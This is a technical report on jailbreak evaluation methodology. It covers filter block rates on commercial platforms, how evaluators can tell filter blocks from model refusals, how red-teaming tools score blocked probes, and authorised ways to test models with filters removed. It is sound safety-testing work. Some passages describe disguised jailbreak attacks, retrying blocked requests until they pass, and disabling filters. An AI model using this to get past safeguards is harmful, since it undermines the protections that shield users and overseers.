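The tiered version let the model answer more harmful requests than the simple filter did, but it refused fewer harmless ones. Most of that difference came from the thresholds. When the researchers raised the simple filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765, it matched the tiered version's 4.0% refusal rate on harmless questions and let the model answer slightly fewer harmful requests, 4.6% against 5.6%. They chose the new threshold using the same prompts they tested it on, so it might do worse on others.

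### Three commercial platforms

Both of these studies assembled their own filtered systems. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* instead compares the filters that three large cloud platforms sell with their models. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and advertises them in the same article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in filters leave gaps. The article doesn't name the platforms, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, and the platforms may well have changed their filters since.

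The design is still useful because Unit 42 ran the same underlying model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. According to human reviewers, the 123 jailbreak prompts had all succeeded in earlier tests.

In one run with only the input filters on, Platform 1 blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreak prompts (53%), Platform 2 blocked 112 (91%) and Platform 3 blocked 114 (93%). They also blocked 1, 6 and 131 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, respectively. Platform 2 caught almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 with far fewer mistakes. Platform 3's block rate was high partly because it blocked so much in general, and 95 of its 131 mistakes were mathematics questions.

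Unit 42 then switched the input filters off and the output filters on. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 prompts, leaving 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch.

| Platform | Refused by the model | Caught by the output filter | Harmful answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 109 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 109 | 8 | 6 |

The output filters caught between 57% and 93% of the harmful answers they received. This range is imprecise because there were so few harmful answers, but it is the right measure of the filters' performance. As a share of all the prompts, they caught only 7% to 11%, which makes them look weaker than they were.

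Elsewhere in the article, Unit 42 reports that the output filters caught 2, 1 and 0 prompts. Those numbers would make sense if they cover only prompts that got past the input filter, as one passage suggests, but the article is unclear on this. Unit 42 also counts 51 jailbreak prompts that Platform 1's input filter missed, although 123 minus 65 is 58. The counts from the run with input filters off do add up to 123 on every platform.

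If the model responds to a prompt the same way each time, the two runs together show that only 14 of the 123 prompts could have drawn harmful answers. The model would therefore have refused at least 100 of the 114 prompts that Platform 3's input filter blocked, even without the filter.

This is the reverse of the Jev study. Unit 42 found no harmful answers among the prompts that Platform 3's input filter missed, so that system's ASR was zero, close to the 2.4% of harmful requests answered behind Jev. Without input or output filters, Unit 42's model would have given harmful answers to about 11% of its prompts, while Qwen answered 73%. The filtered scores alone don't show this gap, though the unfiltered rates can't be used to rank the two models because the prompts and scoring were different.

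### Why the block rates differ

The table gives input filters only. Prompt Guard is left out because it flagged every harmless request in the test by Xin and colleagues.

| Filter and study | Harmful prompts | Blocked or flagged | Harmless prompts blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, Xin and colleagues | Ten attacks, seven models | 1% to 100% | 5% |
| Llama Guard, Xin and colleagues | Ten attacks, seven models | 35% to 100% | 6% |
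| Jev at 0.5, Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Plain requests, XSTest and AdvBench | 90.5% and 99.4% | 9.6% |
| Jev at 0.9, Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Plain requests, XSTest and AdvBench | 75.5% and 98.1% | 0.4% |
| Platforms 1, 2 and 3, Unit 42 | 123 known jailbreaks | 53%, 91% and 93% | 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of filter. On the same CodeChameleon prompts for Mistral, GradSafe flagged none, OpenAI's filter 3%, Llama Guard 43% and o3 99%. Results also depend on the filter's threshold. When Jev's threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of unsafe XSTest requests it blocked fell from 181 to 151 out of 200, and the number of harmless questions it blocked fell from 24 to 1.

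The type of attack can matter more than either. OpenAI's filter flagged between 3% and 100% of the prompts aimed at Mistral, depending on which attack produced them. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower the average block rate considerably by changing how many prompts the test set takes from each attack. Zhang and colleagues found a block rate of 28% to 30% for encoded prompts, which is low compared with the rates in this table but well within the range for disguised requests.

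Filter scores differ between benchmarks even for plain requests. Jev gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.98 and unsafe XSTest requests 0.87, so raising the threshold let many more of the XSTest requests through but hardly affected the AdvBench ones. A team that calibrated its filter on AdvBench alone would probably overestimate how much of another test set the filter would stop.

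## How can an evaluator tell whether the filter or the model refused?

Most of the researchers who measured those block rates ran the filters themselves, so they knew when a filter had acted. Someone testing a commercial product from outside has to infer this from the information returned with each reply. In the example of system A, the evaluator's records correctly showed that the input filter had blocked 340 of the 400 probes, but real records can be wrong.

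### What mislabelled blocks do to the score

Suppose 100 of the 340 blocks are silent, and the evaluator logs them as refusals by the model. The evaluator then counts 160 probes as having reached the model, when only 60 did. The model gave 12 harmful answers, so the ASR among reached probes appears to be 12/160, or 7.5%, when it should be 12/60, or 20%. In general, if R probes reach the model, H of them get harmful answers, and the evaluator mistakes M blocks for model refusals, the apparent rate is H/(R + M).

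System B, which had no filter, had a rate of 10%. A's model looks worse than B's when the records are correct, but better when they contain the 100 errors. The two models would look equal with 60 errors, which is fewer than one in five of the blocks.

The wrong figure also looks more precise. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 13%, which is narrower than the correct interval of 12% to 32% and leaves out the correct rate of 20%.

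Missed blocks can also make the worst-case limits on model ASR exclude the true value. With correct records, the limits are 3% and 88%. An evaluator who counts only 240 of the 340 blocks would calculate an upper limit of (12 + 240)/400, or 63%. But if A's model would have complied with 300 of the blocked probes, its model ASR is 78%, which is above that limit. If all 340 blocks were silent, both limits would be 3%, and the evaluator would seem to have measured the model's ASR exactly.

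The opposite mistake inflates the rate. If the evaluator logged 24 of the model's 48 refusals as filter blocks, the ASR among probes that appeared to reach the model would be 12/36, or 33%. Neither mistake changes the system ASR.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based on how directly each kind of evidence shows whether the filter or the model refused.

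| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | What each filter decided | Outsiders rarely have them, and they may not cover every filter |
| Block fields in the reply | That a filter acted, and often whether it blocked the prompt or the answer | Providers use the same words differently, and other software may drop the fields |
| Name of the model that answered | That a substitute wrote the reply | The requested model's name can appear on a reply it didn't write |
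| Token counts | That a model wrote text the user never received | Blocked prompts have token counts too |
| Probes with known outcomes | Whether the test set-up can detect a block | They don't settle what happened to any other probe |
| Response time | A hint that the model never ran | Server load and answer length also change it |
| Wording of the refusal | Sometimes, that a model wrote it | Filters and models use the same sentences |

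Logs are the first thing to check because they can record the filter's decision directly. KQL Search's *Foundry*, a third-party query for the logs of Microsoft's Foundry platform for building AI products, shows what a customer might have. For each request, the query extracts the prompt, the name of the requested model and a list of filter results, each with its source type and whether the filter blocked the content. An outside evaluator would need the customer or the provider to share such logs. Whoever shares them may have a stake in the score, so the evaluator would be sensible to check a sample against the replies it received.

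### Block signals on Azure, Gemini and Claude

Without logs, an evaluator's best evidence is usually in the fields that the API (the interface through which software calls the model) returns with each reply.

On Azure, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, the general code for a bad request. In Microsoft's example, the error has the code "content_filter" and a field that identifies the prompt as the problem. This field is more reliable than the error text, which refers to a filtered response even though the filter blocked the prompt. When the output filter blocks an answer, the request succeeds with code 200, and the "finish reason", which records why the answer ended, is "content_filter". An evaluator who samples several answers to one prompt gets a finish reason for each, because the filter can remove one answer and pass another.

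According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, Azure can also return a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in both the prompt and the answer, and report whether the filter blocked either one. The optional jailbreak detector reports "detected" and "filtered" separately. In annotate mode, it flags a prompt but lets it through, so an evaluator who counted every detection as a block would count too many.

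Google offers Gemini through two interfaces that report blocks differently. On Google Cloud, a blocked prompt comes back with a "block reason", which may be prohibited content, "other" or unspecified. An answer has a finish reason instead. SAFETY means that an adjustable filter blocked the answer, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and SPII (sensitive personal information) mean that a filter customers can't adjust blocked it, and STOP means that it ended naturally. A refusal in the model's own words should therefore have the finish reason STOP. Google can also return ratings for each category, but not when the filter is off, so missing ratings don't show that a filter checked the text and found it safe.

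Google's developer interface returns a 400 error for both blocked prompts and blocked answers, according to *Safety settings*. The codes "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" mean that a filter blocked the input. The code "safety" can refer to either the input or the response, so an evaluator who sees only that code can't tell whether the model never ran or wrote something harmful that the filter then removed.

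Anthropic separates three cases for Claude. When a classifier refuses, the reply is successful but has the "stop reason" "refusal", usually with the policy area that triggered it, such as "cyber". Input that fails a validation check produces a 400 error. When the model itself refuses, the reply is text with no special label.

OpenAI's API seems to use "refusal" in nearly the opposite way from Anthropic's. A commenter in *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes policy blocks as 400 errors and says that a refusal by the model can appear in a separate "refusal" field. An evaluator who interprets the word the same way for both companies would assign one company's refusals to the wrong layer. Anthropic's sample code for its agent software could encourage this mistake, because it prints "The model declined this request." when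 the stop reason is "refusal".

The signals can also differ between one company's products. In Anthropic's Managed Agents product, a turn that a classifier refused can have the stop reason "end_turn", which usually marks a normal finish, and no details of the refusal. In batch jobs, a refused request counts as "succeeded", so an evaluator who looks only for failed requests would miss it.

### How the fields fail

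A reply can contain both a refusal and a label, called the finish reason, that attributes the refusal to a filter. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes a widely used programming library for AI agents that, by default, raises an error for a content-filter finish reason only if the reply is empty. If the provider sends "I cannot help with that" along with the label, the library passes the sentence on as ordinary output. The refusal then appears to come from the model, unless the test software has kept the finish reason.

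Filters can also fail and let text through unscreened. Azure marks such replies with an error object, which Microsoft advises developers to look for in the "content_filter_results" field. In early 2025 a developer posted an example on Microsoft's content filter forum page. A blocklist had stopped a forbidden term in prompts but not in answers. The answer came back with a normal finish reason and the message "The contents are not filtered". But the error was in "content_filter_result", without the final "s", and the documented field was empty, so software that followed the documentation would have missed the error.

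In a jailbreak test, a failure like this could make the filter look weaker than it is, because it lets through harmful answers that the filter would normally stop. The evaluator also accidentally sees how the unfiltered model responds to a few probes. The evaluator can easily misread both effects if the records don't show which replies went unscreened.

Some labels are accurate but don't show what triggered the filter. Another developer on the same forum page was running long research tasks with OpenAI's o3-deep-research model, and occasionally one ended as "incomplete" with "content_filter" as the reason. The developer couldn't tell whether the prompt or the model's output had triggered the filter. The filter may also have screened documents that the tasks fetched. Repeating a task didn't settle the question, because the same file and research topic sometimes went through without trouble.

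An evaluator can use a reply's labels to detect a safeguard only if the provider reports it there. A Fable 5 safeguard weakened some answers without notice, and no check of the labels would have detected it until Anthropic made it visible.

### When another model answers

Several recent Claude models can pass flagged requests to another model, depending on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the routes for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Flagged cybersecurity requests to either model may go to Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, but those sent to Opus 5 don't go to another model. Both models block outright any attempt to extract their hidden reasoning. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a harmless message can trigger a switch if an attached document looks dangerous.

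Only Anthropic's apps switch models by default, so the same malware request to Opus 5.5 could get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app but just a refusal code through the API.

The API does disclose the switch. Anthropic documents three traces of it:

- The reply's "model" field names the model that produced it.
- A "fallback" block marks the point where one model's output gives way to another's, and names both models.
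- A usage record lists every attempt, including those that a classifier declined.

The usage record is the safest of the three. Under sticky routing, later turns go straight to the fallback model. No model declines them, so they have no fallback block, but the usage record still shows that the fallback model ran and the requested model didn't. If a classifier interrupts a streaming answer, the opening message has already named the requested model, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. An evaluator who reads only the opening message will credit the whole answer to the requested model, even though the fallback model wrote the rest.

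The "model" field can mislead even when the API doesn't switch models. In Anthropic's example of a plain refusal, the field contains "claude-fable-5" although the reply has no text. A fast benchmark run could also record refusals where a slower one would record the substitute model's answers, because the API returns the original refusal without trying the substitute if the substitute has reached its rate limit.

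Benchmark tables from 2026 label some results "with fallback", meaning the score includes answers from a substitute model. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 this way in June, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests. About 8% of tasks in its main index involved a switch to Opus 4.8, most of them scientific questions. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) used Anthropic's default routing to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 and reported that the substitutes wrote about 4% of output tokens. The two figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of output tokens.

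These tests measure ability rather than safety, but they show how much a fallback model can add to a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

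Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took part. Claude Code, the program used to run Fable 5, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer. Because the classifiers determined which tasks each model received, the gap doesn't show which model is better, but the breakdown at least keeps Opus 4.8's answers out of Fable 5's score.

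A substitute model can distort a jailbreak score in either direction. Suppose system A had passed 100 of its 340 blocked probes to another model, which gave harmful answers to 30. System ASR would be 42/400, or 10.5%. An evaluator who missed the switch would calculate the ASR among reached probes as 42/160, or 26%, instead of 20%. If the substitute had refused all 100, the evaluator would calculate 7.5%, the same as with the silent blocks.

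### What token counts can show

Providers charge by the token, so they count the tokens in each request and reply. In Anthropic's example of a classifier refusal, the usage record shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens. The input count appears even when a classifier stops the request before the model processes it, so it doesn't show that the model processed the prompt. The output count is more useful, because zero means the model had written nothing when the classifier blocked the request.

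A reply with no text but a positive output token count suggests that the model answered and a filter removed the answer. In *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, a developer posting as pamims described an Azure reply with no content, a content-filter finish reason and a positive token count. The developer could piece together the missing message from the raw data, and another participant explained that the model had produced a result and Azure had filtered it out. But the per-category results showed no filter as triggered, so in this case the token count was better evidence than the category fields.

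Zero output tokens are weaker evidence on Gemini that the model wrote nothing. In Google's example of an answer blocked as dangerous content, the token count is 38 for the prompt and 38 for the whole exchange, which leaves none for the answer. But the filter gave that answer a score of 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, so the model must have written something. If real replies follow the example, the model may have complied even when the count is zero.

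Fallback can also hide tokens. If a classifier interrupts Claude partway through an answer that isn't streaming, the API drops the partial text and the substitute model starts over. The reply then looks as though the classifier acted before Claude wrote anything. Only the record of each attempt shows the tokens Claude had already produced.

### Probes with known outcomes

An evaluator can test the set-up by including a few probes whose correct outcome is known in advance. The simplest is a harmless request that any working system should answer. Xinyu He (2026), a Microsoft employee, reported on the company's help forum that a GPT-5.4 deployment had begun to answer "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." even when the user wrote "hi", although neither the code nor the system prompt had changed. A jailbreak benchmark run that day would have recorded a nearly perfect safety score,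 but including a greeting as a probe would have exposed the problem.

It makes sense to spread these harmless probes through the run, because account monitoring may cause a system that answers normally at the start to refuse everything by probe 300. A harmless probe that passes shows only that the system was working at that moment, not which layer refused the harmful probe before it.

Sending a probe that the filter is known to block checks for the opposite failure, in which the evaluator assumes a filter is working when it isn't. On the same forum, Klymok described setting up content filters on Azure and trying to trigger every category, but none of them blocked anything. An evaluator who assumed those filters were working would have attributed the model's refusals to them. The probe also shows what a block looks like in the evaluator's own records, after the reply has passed through all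 the test software.

Providers have sometimes supplied such a control. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a test string that made the API return a refusal, so that developers could check their handling of it. A later version of the page omits the string. Microsoft suggests sending queries to a non-production model in its testing interface, where a message shows which risk was detected and where the filter intervened. A fixed string is a good test of whether the software records blocks correctly, but it doesn't show how the classifier treats real requests. A control for the input filter also leaves the output filter untested.

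A third control would be a harmless marker, such as an instruction to end every reply with the sum of two given numbers. A filter's stock message can't contain the right sum, so a refusal that does must have come from a model. This is an argument from how the pipeline works rather than an established method, and it has several weaknesses:

- The model may refuse without following the marker instruction, so a missing marker proves little.
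- An output filter removes the marker along with the answer.
- A substitute model can follow the instruction too.
- Extra text may change how the filter or the model treats the probe, so the evaluator should run some probes both with and without it.

The evaluator can partly correct for missing markers. Suppose 75% of refusals known to come from the model include the marker. If 36 refusals in the main run include it, the model probably wrote about 36/0.75, or 48, refusals. This assumes that the model includes the marker equally often in both sets of refusals, which may not be true if the probes in one set are more extreme.

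### Response time and wording

Response time alone is ambiguous evidence of whether the filter or the model refused. A filter that blocks a request before the model runs should respond faster than a model writing a long answer, but a one-sentence refusal from the model is also fast, and an output filter may act only after the model has written a full reply. When Anthropic's API reroutes a blocked request and streams the answer from a substitute model, the wait for the first data includes the declined attempt, so the response may start later than it would for a request that passed. Timing is most useful when compared with the control probes, sent at about the same time and with replies of similar length.

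The wording of a refusal is the weakest evidence of whether the filter or the model refused. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described sending GPT-4.1 a single Japanese word, the name of a bean-filled pancake. The request went through normally in one Japanese script, but in another it returned "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." and the status "incomplete", although Yoshioka had turned all the content filters off. A forum moderator's reply blamed both the model's own refusal behaviour and an "internal risk classifier". The status arguably points to a filter, since a model that finished a short refusal would normally return a complete reply. Nobody in the thread established which it was.

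In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reports that requests about booking medical appointments returned the same sentence. The refusals stopped after Mujtaba moved the deployment to a different Azure region. One forum member first suspected a safety layer that customers can't configure, then suggested that an overloaded server might return a stock refusal instead of a capacity error. If that guess is right, some apparent refusals come from neither the model's training nor a safety filter.

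The wording of a refusal is better evidence that it came from a model than that it came from a filter. A reply that discusses the details of the request and offers a relevant alternative almost certainly came from a model, though perhaps from a substitute for the one being tested. Getting the same sentence in reply to each of 100 unrelated probes suggests a filter, but some models repeat themselves nearly as exactly.

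### Probes that remain unclear

Even after these checks, some refusals could have come from either layer, and the evaluator can record them as unclear. If 100 of system A's refusals are unclear and another 240 certainly came from the filter, the ASR among reached probes lies between 12/160 (7.5%), if the model made all 100 unclear refusals, and 12/60 (20%), if the filter did. For the worst-case limits on model ASR, the evaluator should count all 100 as blocked, which keeps the upper limit at 88%. Counting them as model refusals would lower it to 63% without evidence that the model had refused.

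## How do testing tools score a request that was blocked?

An evaluator who knows which probes a filter blocked must still decide how to score them. Evaluators often use ready-made software that sends the prompts, passes the replies to a judge and calculates the result, so the software's default settings may determine how blocked probes count.

### Four ways to count a block

A tool can count a blocked probe as a refusal, leave it out of the calculation, treat it as an error and retry, or record it as a separate outcome. In system A, the filter blocked 340 of 400 probes, and the model gave 12 harmful answers and 48 refusals.

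| How the tool counts a block | Result for system A | What it measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a refusal | 12/400, or 3% | System ASR | How often the product delivered a harmful answer |
| Left out | 12/60, or 20% | ASR among reached probes | How often the model gave a harmful answer to prompts the filter passed |
| As an error, with retries | 12/60, or 20%, if every retry fails and the tool then drops the probe | Depends on the number of retries | How the system responds to someone who repeats blocked requests |
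| As a separate outcome | 12 harmful, 48 refused, 340 blocked | System ASR, ASR among reached probes and the limits on model ASR | Either of the first two claims, and that model ASR is between 3% and 88% |

None of the four gives model ASR as a single number.

Leaving blocks out gives the correct ASR among reached probes only if the filter acted before the model did. Suppose system A also had an output filter, which made 30 of the 340 blocks. Those 30 probes reached the model, bringing the total that reached it to 90. The model wrote between 12 and 42 harmful answers, depending on how many of the 30 blocked answers were harmful. The true rate is between 13% and 47%, but a tool that dropped all 340 blocks would report 20%.

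A tool can also mix these conventions by accident. Azure returns an error for a blocked prompt, but for most blocked answers it returns a successful reply with no text. A tool that drops errors and counts empty replies as harmless would leave out the 310 blocked prompts and treat the 30 blocked answers as refusals. It would report 12/90, or 13%, the lowest rate compatible with the results.

Retrying makes sense after a network fault, but a block is a test result, and repeating a blocked request until it gets through changes what the test measures. Suppose 40 of the 340 blocked probes got through on a later attempt and the model gave harmful answers to 10 of them. System ASR would rise from 3% (12/400) to 5.5% (22/400). That is a fair figure for an attacker who repeats blocked requests, but it isn't comparable with the score of a system tested with only one attempt per probe.

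### PyRIT counts a full block as a refusal

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, its refusal scorer normally asks a language model whether a reply is a refusal. If a filter has blocked the whole reply, PyRIT records "blocked" in the "response_error" field, and the scorer returns "true" without asking the language model. In the example in Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, the explanation for this score is "Content was filtered, constituting a refusal."

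Microsoft added the refusal scorer because its severity scorers tended to rate refusals as harmful. "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" could get a high score just for mentioning a bomb. PyRIT can therefore check for refusals first and rate severity separately. The "blocked" value reduces the computation needed for that check and avoids a possible mistake by the judge.

This rule suits a test of the whole system, since a user whose request was fully blocked received nothing harmful. It is misleading in a test of the model. For system A, it would count 388 refusals, or 97% of the probes, although the model made only 48 of them. If an output filter blocked the response, PyRIT could even record a refusal when the model had complied.

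PyRIT scores a partly blocked reply normally, using the text that remains. This is reasonable for either kind of test, because the text shows part of what the model did. But if the filter cut the reply off just before the dangerous part, the judge won't see that part, and the reply may look safer than it was.

The scorer also counts irrelevant answers as refusals when it is given the original request. In Microsoft's example, a guacamole recipe counts as a refusal to explain renewable energy. A weak model that gives an irrelevant answer because it can't interpret a disguised request could therefore be scored as refusing it. A researcher with the full records can use the "blocked" field to separate the blocks from everything else, which isn't possible from a published refusal rate alone.

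### Inspect can produce either score

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three main outcomes for a sample, which in a jailbreak test would be one probe:

- A *verdict* is a score for the model's answer, and it counts in the denominator.
- An *error* means that something broke, such as a connection or the scoring code. If scoring fails, the sample has no score from that scorer and doesn't count.
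- An *unscored* result means that scoring finished without a verdict, for example because the judge's reply was unreadable. It doesn't count either, but Inspect reports how many there were.

In UK AISI's example, a run has one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Accuracy is 1/2, provided the run continues after the error. If the sample with the scoring error had failed before the model finished, and the evaluator had set Inspect to score unfinished work, that sample could have counted as wrong, making accuracy 1/3.

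Testing tools can score a provider's block as a result or record it as an error. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to Claude, Inspect records the stop reason "content_filter" and usually the policy area, such as "cyber". By default, it then scores the block like any other model output, usually as a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task."

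UK AISI's warning is about tests of ability, where a zero makes the model look incapable. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI's review of 6,390 test transcripts, also treated refusals as a quality problem. In a jailbreak test, a zero normally means that the system gave no harmful answer, so the same default makes the model look safe.

An evaluator can change this with the "fail_on_refusal" setting, which turns a classifier block into an error. By default, one error stops the whole run, so the evaluator also has to tell Inspect to continue. If the scorer gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, system A would score 12/400, or 3%, under the default settings. With both settings changed, the 340 blocks would be excluded from the denominator and the score would be 12/60, or 20%. Telling Inspect to score samples after errors could count the blocks as zeros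 again and return the score to 3%.

The number of attempts can change too. Inspect includes ready-made agents, programs that let a model work through a task in several steps. One of them, deepagent, retries a refused step three times by default, while another, react, doesn't retry. Two evaluators could therefore send the same probes to the same system but unintentionally give it different numbers of chances to comply.

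### How averaging loses the label

Inspect has a separate label, NOANSWER, for empty replies and for refusals that the scorer detects. By default, NOANSWER counts as zero, the same as INCORRECT, and both are included in the denominator. When an evaluator runs each probe several times, Inspect averages the repeats before calculating the final score. The default averaging method converts NOANSWER to zero, which erases the label.

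Unscored results can also disappear from the summary when a probe is repeated. Suppose a probe runs twice and gets one harmful answer, scored 1, and one block. If the scorer labels the block NOANSWER, it counts as 0 and the average is 0.5. If the scorer marks the block as unscored, Inspect averages only the remaining score and gets 1.0. The summary then reports one scored sample and no unscored ones, though the scores for each repeat still include the original results.

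Inspect also lets a scorer give a reason for each result. The standard reasons "refusal" and "no_response" both attribute the outcome to the model under test, and there is no standard reason for a provider's filter. The field accepts any text, so an evaluator could add "input filter block" and "output filter block". Inspect's details of a classifier refusal don't specify whether the input or the output was blocked, so the evaluator would have to infer that from other evidence, such as the number of output tokens.

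If one Claude model declines a request and another answers it instead, Inspect records the names of both models. It can't record which policy area triggered the switch, because Anthropic's API reports the policy area only when the request ends in a refusal.

### HELM Safety and HarmBench

HELM Safety is a public ranking from Stanford University. Its first version, described by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues in *HELM Safety*, tested 24 models on five benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, two AI judges rated each answer and HELM averaged their scores. The article discusses judges that refuse to give a rating, but not how HELM scores a request that a provider's filter has blocked.

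HELM's release notes cover blocked requests but don't show how they're scored either. According to Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, version 0.2.3 stopped retrying content-filter errors, and version 0.5.0 improved the handling of blocked content on Google's Vertex AI. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, later versions improved the handling of Gemini's blocks and added support for Azure's content filter. Version 0.5.6 also fixed a bug in how AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark in HELM, handled empty responses. From these notes, a block could count as a safe answer or a missing one, and its treatment may have changed between versions.

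HELM sometimes includes the filter setting in the model's name. Its release notes list AIR-Bench results for "Gemini 1.5 Flash (001, default safety)", while a results directory from Stanford NLP (2024) has a run of the same model labelled "safety-block-none". Readers can at least tell from these labels that the results may describe different systems.

HarmBench scores can come from quite different tests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation disguises its requests with 16 attack methods and uses its own judge, a classifier based on Llama 2. HELM sends the requests directly and uses different judges. The description gives no rule for counting blocked requests in either version, so readers can't tell whether a HarmBench score includes them unless whoever ran the test says so.

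Another tool, promptfoo, has its own grader for HarmBench prompts. In a copy of its code on DagsHub, the grader's instructions are to pass a reply if it "is empty or contains a basic refusal", so a block that arrives as an empty reply should count as safe. HarmBench's original judge may treat empty replies differently.

### Errors that look like passes

Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* documents a toolkit that tests AI agents. The toolkit leaves attacks that end in an error out of the attack success rate (ASR), but the documentation doesn't specify whether a filter's block counts as an error or a refusal. The toolkit also has a "passed" field, which is always true for an error. If system A's 340 blocks counted as errors, the ASR would be 20%, but "passed" would be true for 388 of the 400 attacks. The documentation directs users to the "state" field for the verdict instead.

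*Empty output*, from the security company Mindgard, treats an empty reply as a possible fault in the test. Mindgard's software warns the evaluator that such replies may lead to misclassification and suggests checking the connection and the limits on answer length.

Filters can also block requests to the judge. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes a benchmark in which the company's content filter sometimes rejects harmful prompts on their way to the judge. DataRobot marks these results as inconclusive instead of giving them a zero, because the agent under test didn't cause the failure.

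Leaving out inconclusive results can still bias the score, because judges may fail more often on the worst answers. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully judged only 72.8% of the answers that the model DBRX Instruct gave to HarmBench requests, while GPT-4o judged all of them. Claude's failures tended to occur with weaker models on harder benchmarks, where the answers were more harmful. If a judge failed on four of system A's 12 harmful answers and the evaluator dropped them, the ASR among reached probes would be 8/56, or 14%, instead of 20%.

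### What the log needs

An evaluator can avoid committing to one convention by keeping enough information to calculate scores under the others. The fields below are a proposal based on the problems described above, not an established standard.

| Field | Why another researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| Probe identifier, repeat number and attempt number | To count each probe once and separate planned repeats from retries |
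| Date, provider, model version, system prompt and filter settings | To know which system the evaluator tested |
| Requested model and the model that answered | To exclude answers from a substitute |
| Raw status code, stop reason and block fields | To check the evaluator's classification of each block |
| Layer that stopped the request: account check, input filter, output filter, none or unclear | To count the probes that reached the model |
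| Full text of the reply, including partial text, and output token count | To judge the answer again and look for answers that a filter removed |
| Whether the user received the answer | To separate harmful answers written from harmful answers delivered |
| Judge's version, instructions and verdict, including "no verdict" | To separate a harmless answer from a failed judgement |

The raw fields matter because software can lose information when it converts a reply to its own format. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* explains that when a filter blocks a prompt to Gemini, the reply gives the reason in a field called "promptFeedback" and omits the "candidates" field, which would normally hold the answer. One tool might convert the missing field to an empty answer, while another might crash and record an error.

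The layer and the judge's verdict need separate columns. If a single column holds "harmful", "refused" or "blocked", an evaluator who recovers a harmful answer that an output filter blocked can record either what the model wrote or what the filter did, but not both. With separate columns, the evaluator can count that answer among the harmful answers written but not among those delivered.

If the evaluator can't publish the full log because it contains dangerous material, a table of counts for each combination of layer and verdict would still let readers recalculate the scores. System A's table would have only three entries: 340 requests blocked at input with no answer to judge, 48 requests refused by the model, and 12 harmful answers delivered.

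## How can the model be tested with the filters removed?

Even a perfect log of system A's run can't show how the model would have answered the 340 probes that the filter blocked. Finding out requires a run with the filter off. There are three authorised ways to do this, and they differ in how much of the filtering they remove.

### Open weights, lower settings or an agreement

| Route | What it removes | What remains | Who can use it |
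|---|---|---|---|
| Run published weights on the evaluator's own computers | All of the provider's filters, account checks and routing | Trained refusals, plus any system prompt the evaluator adds | Anyone with suitable hardware, if the licence allows it |
| Lower the thresholds in the provider's settings | The filters that customers can adjust | Trained refusals, fixed filters and account checks | Most customers, although providers restrict some settings |
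| Have the developer disable its classifiers | The classifiers that the agreement covers | Trained refusals and any safeguard outside the agreement | The developer's own staff and a few trusted evaluators |

The cleanest way to remove the filters is to run the model's weights locally, where the only filters are those the evaluator installs. Because Cognetti and Krishnamachari controlled both Qwen and Jev, they could save Qwen's answers to requests that Jev would have blocked. But this works only for models with published weights, which tend to lag behind the strongest commercial ones. AISI, the UK institute that created the Inspect software, found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A local result also may not apply to a company's hosted copy of the same model, which could have a different system prompt.

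Lowering the settings is easier for an ordinary customer of a closed model. On Google Cloud, the adjustable filters for Gemini cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Two settings, OFF and BLOCK_NONE, stop them from blocking anything, but only BLOCK_NONE still returns the filter's scores. BLOCK_NONE is more useful to an evaluator because a single run gives both the model's answer and the filter's score for it. The evaluator can then work out which answers a stricter threshold would have blocked. However, Google allows only some customers to use BLOCK_NONE.

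Choosing a filter setting explicitly is safer than relying on the default. The adjustable filters are off by default for recent Gemini models, but Google's instructions for sending requests directly over the web still list a medium threshold as the default.

### What Gemini still blocks

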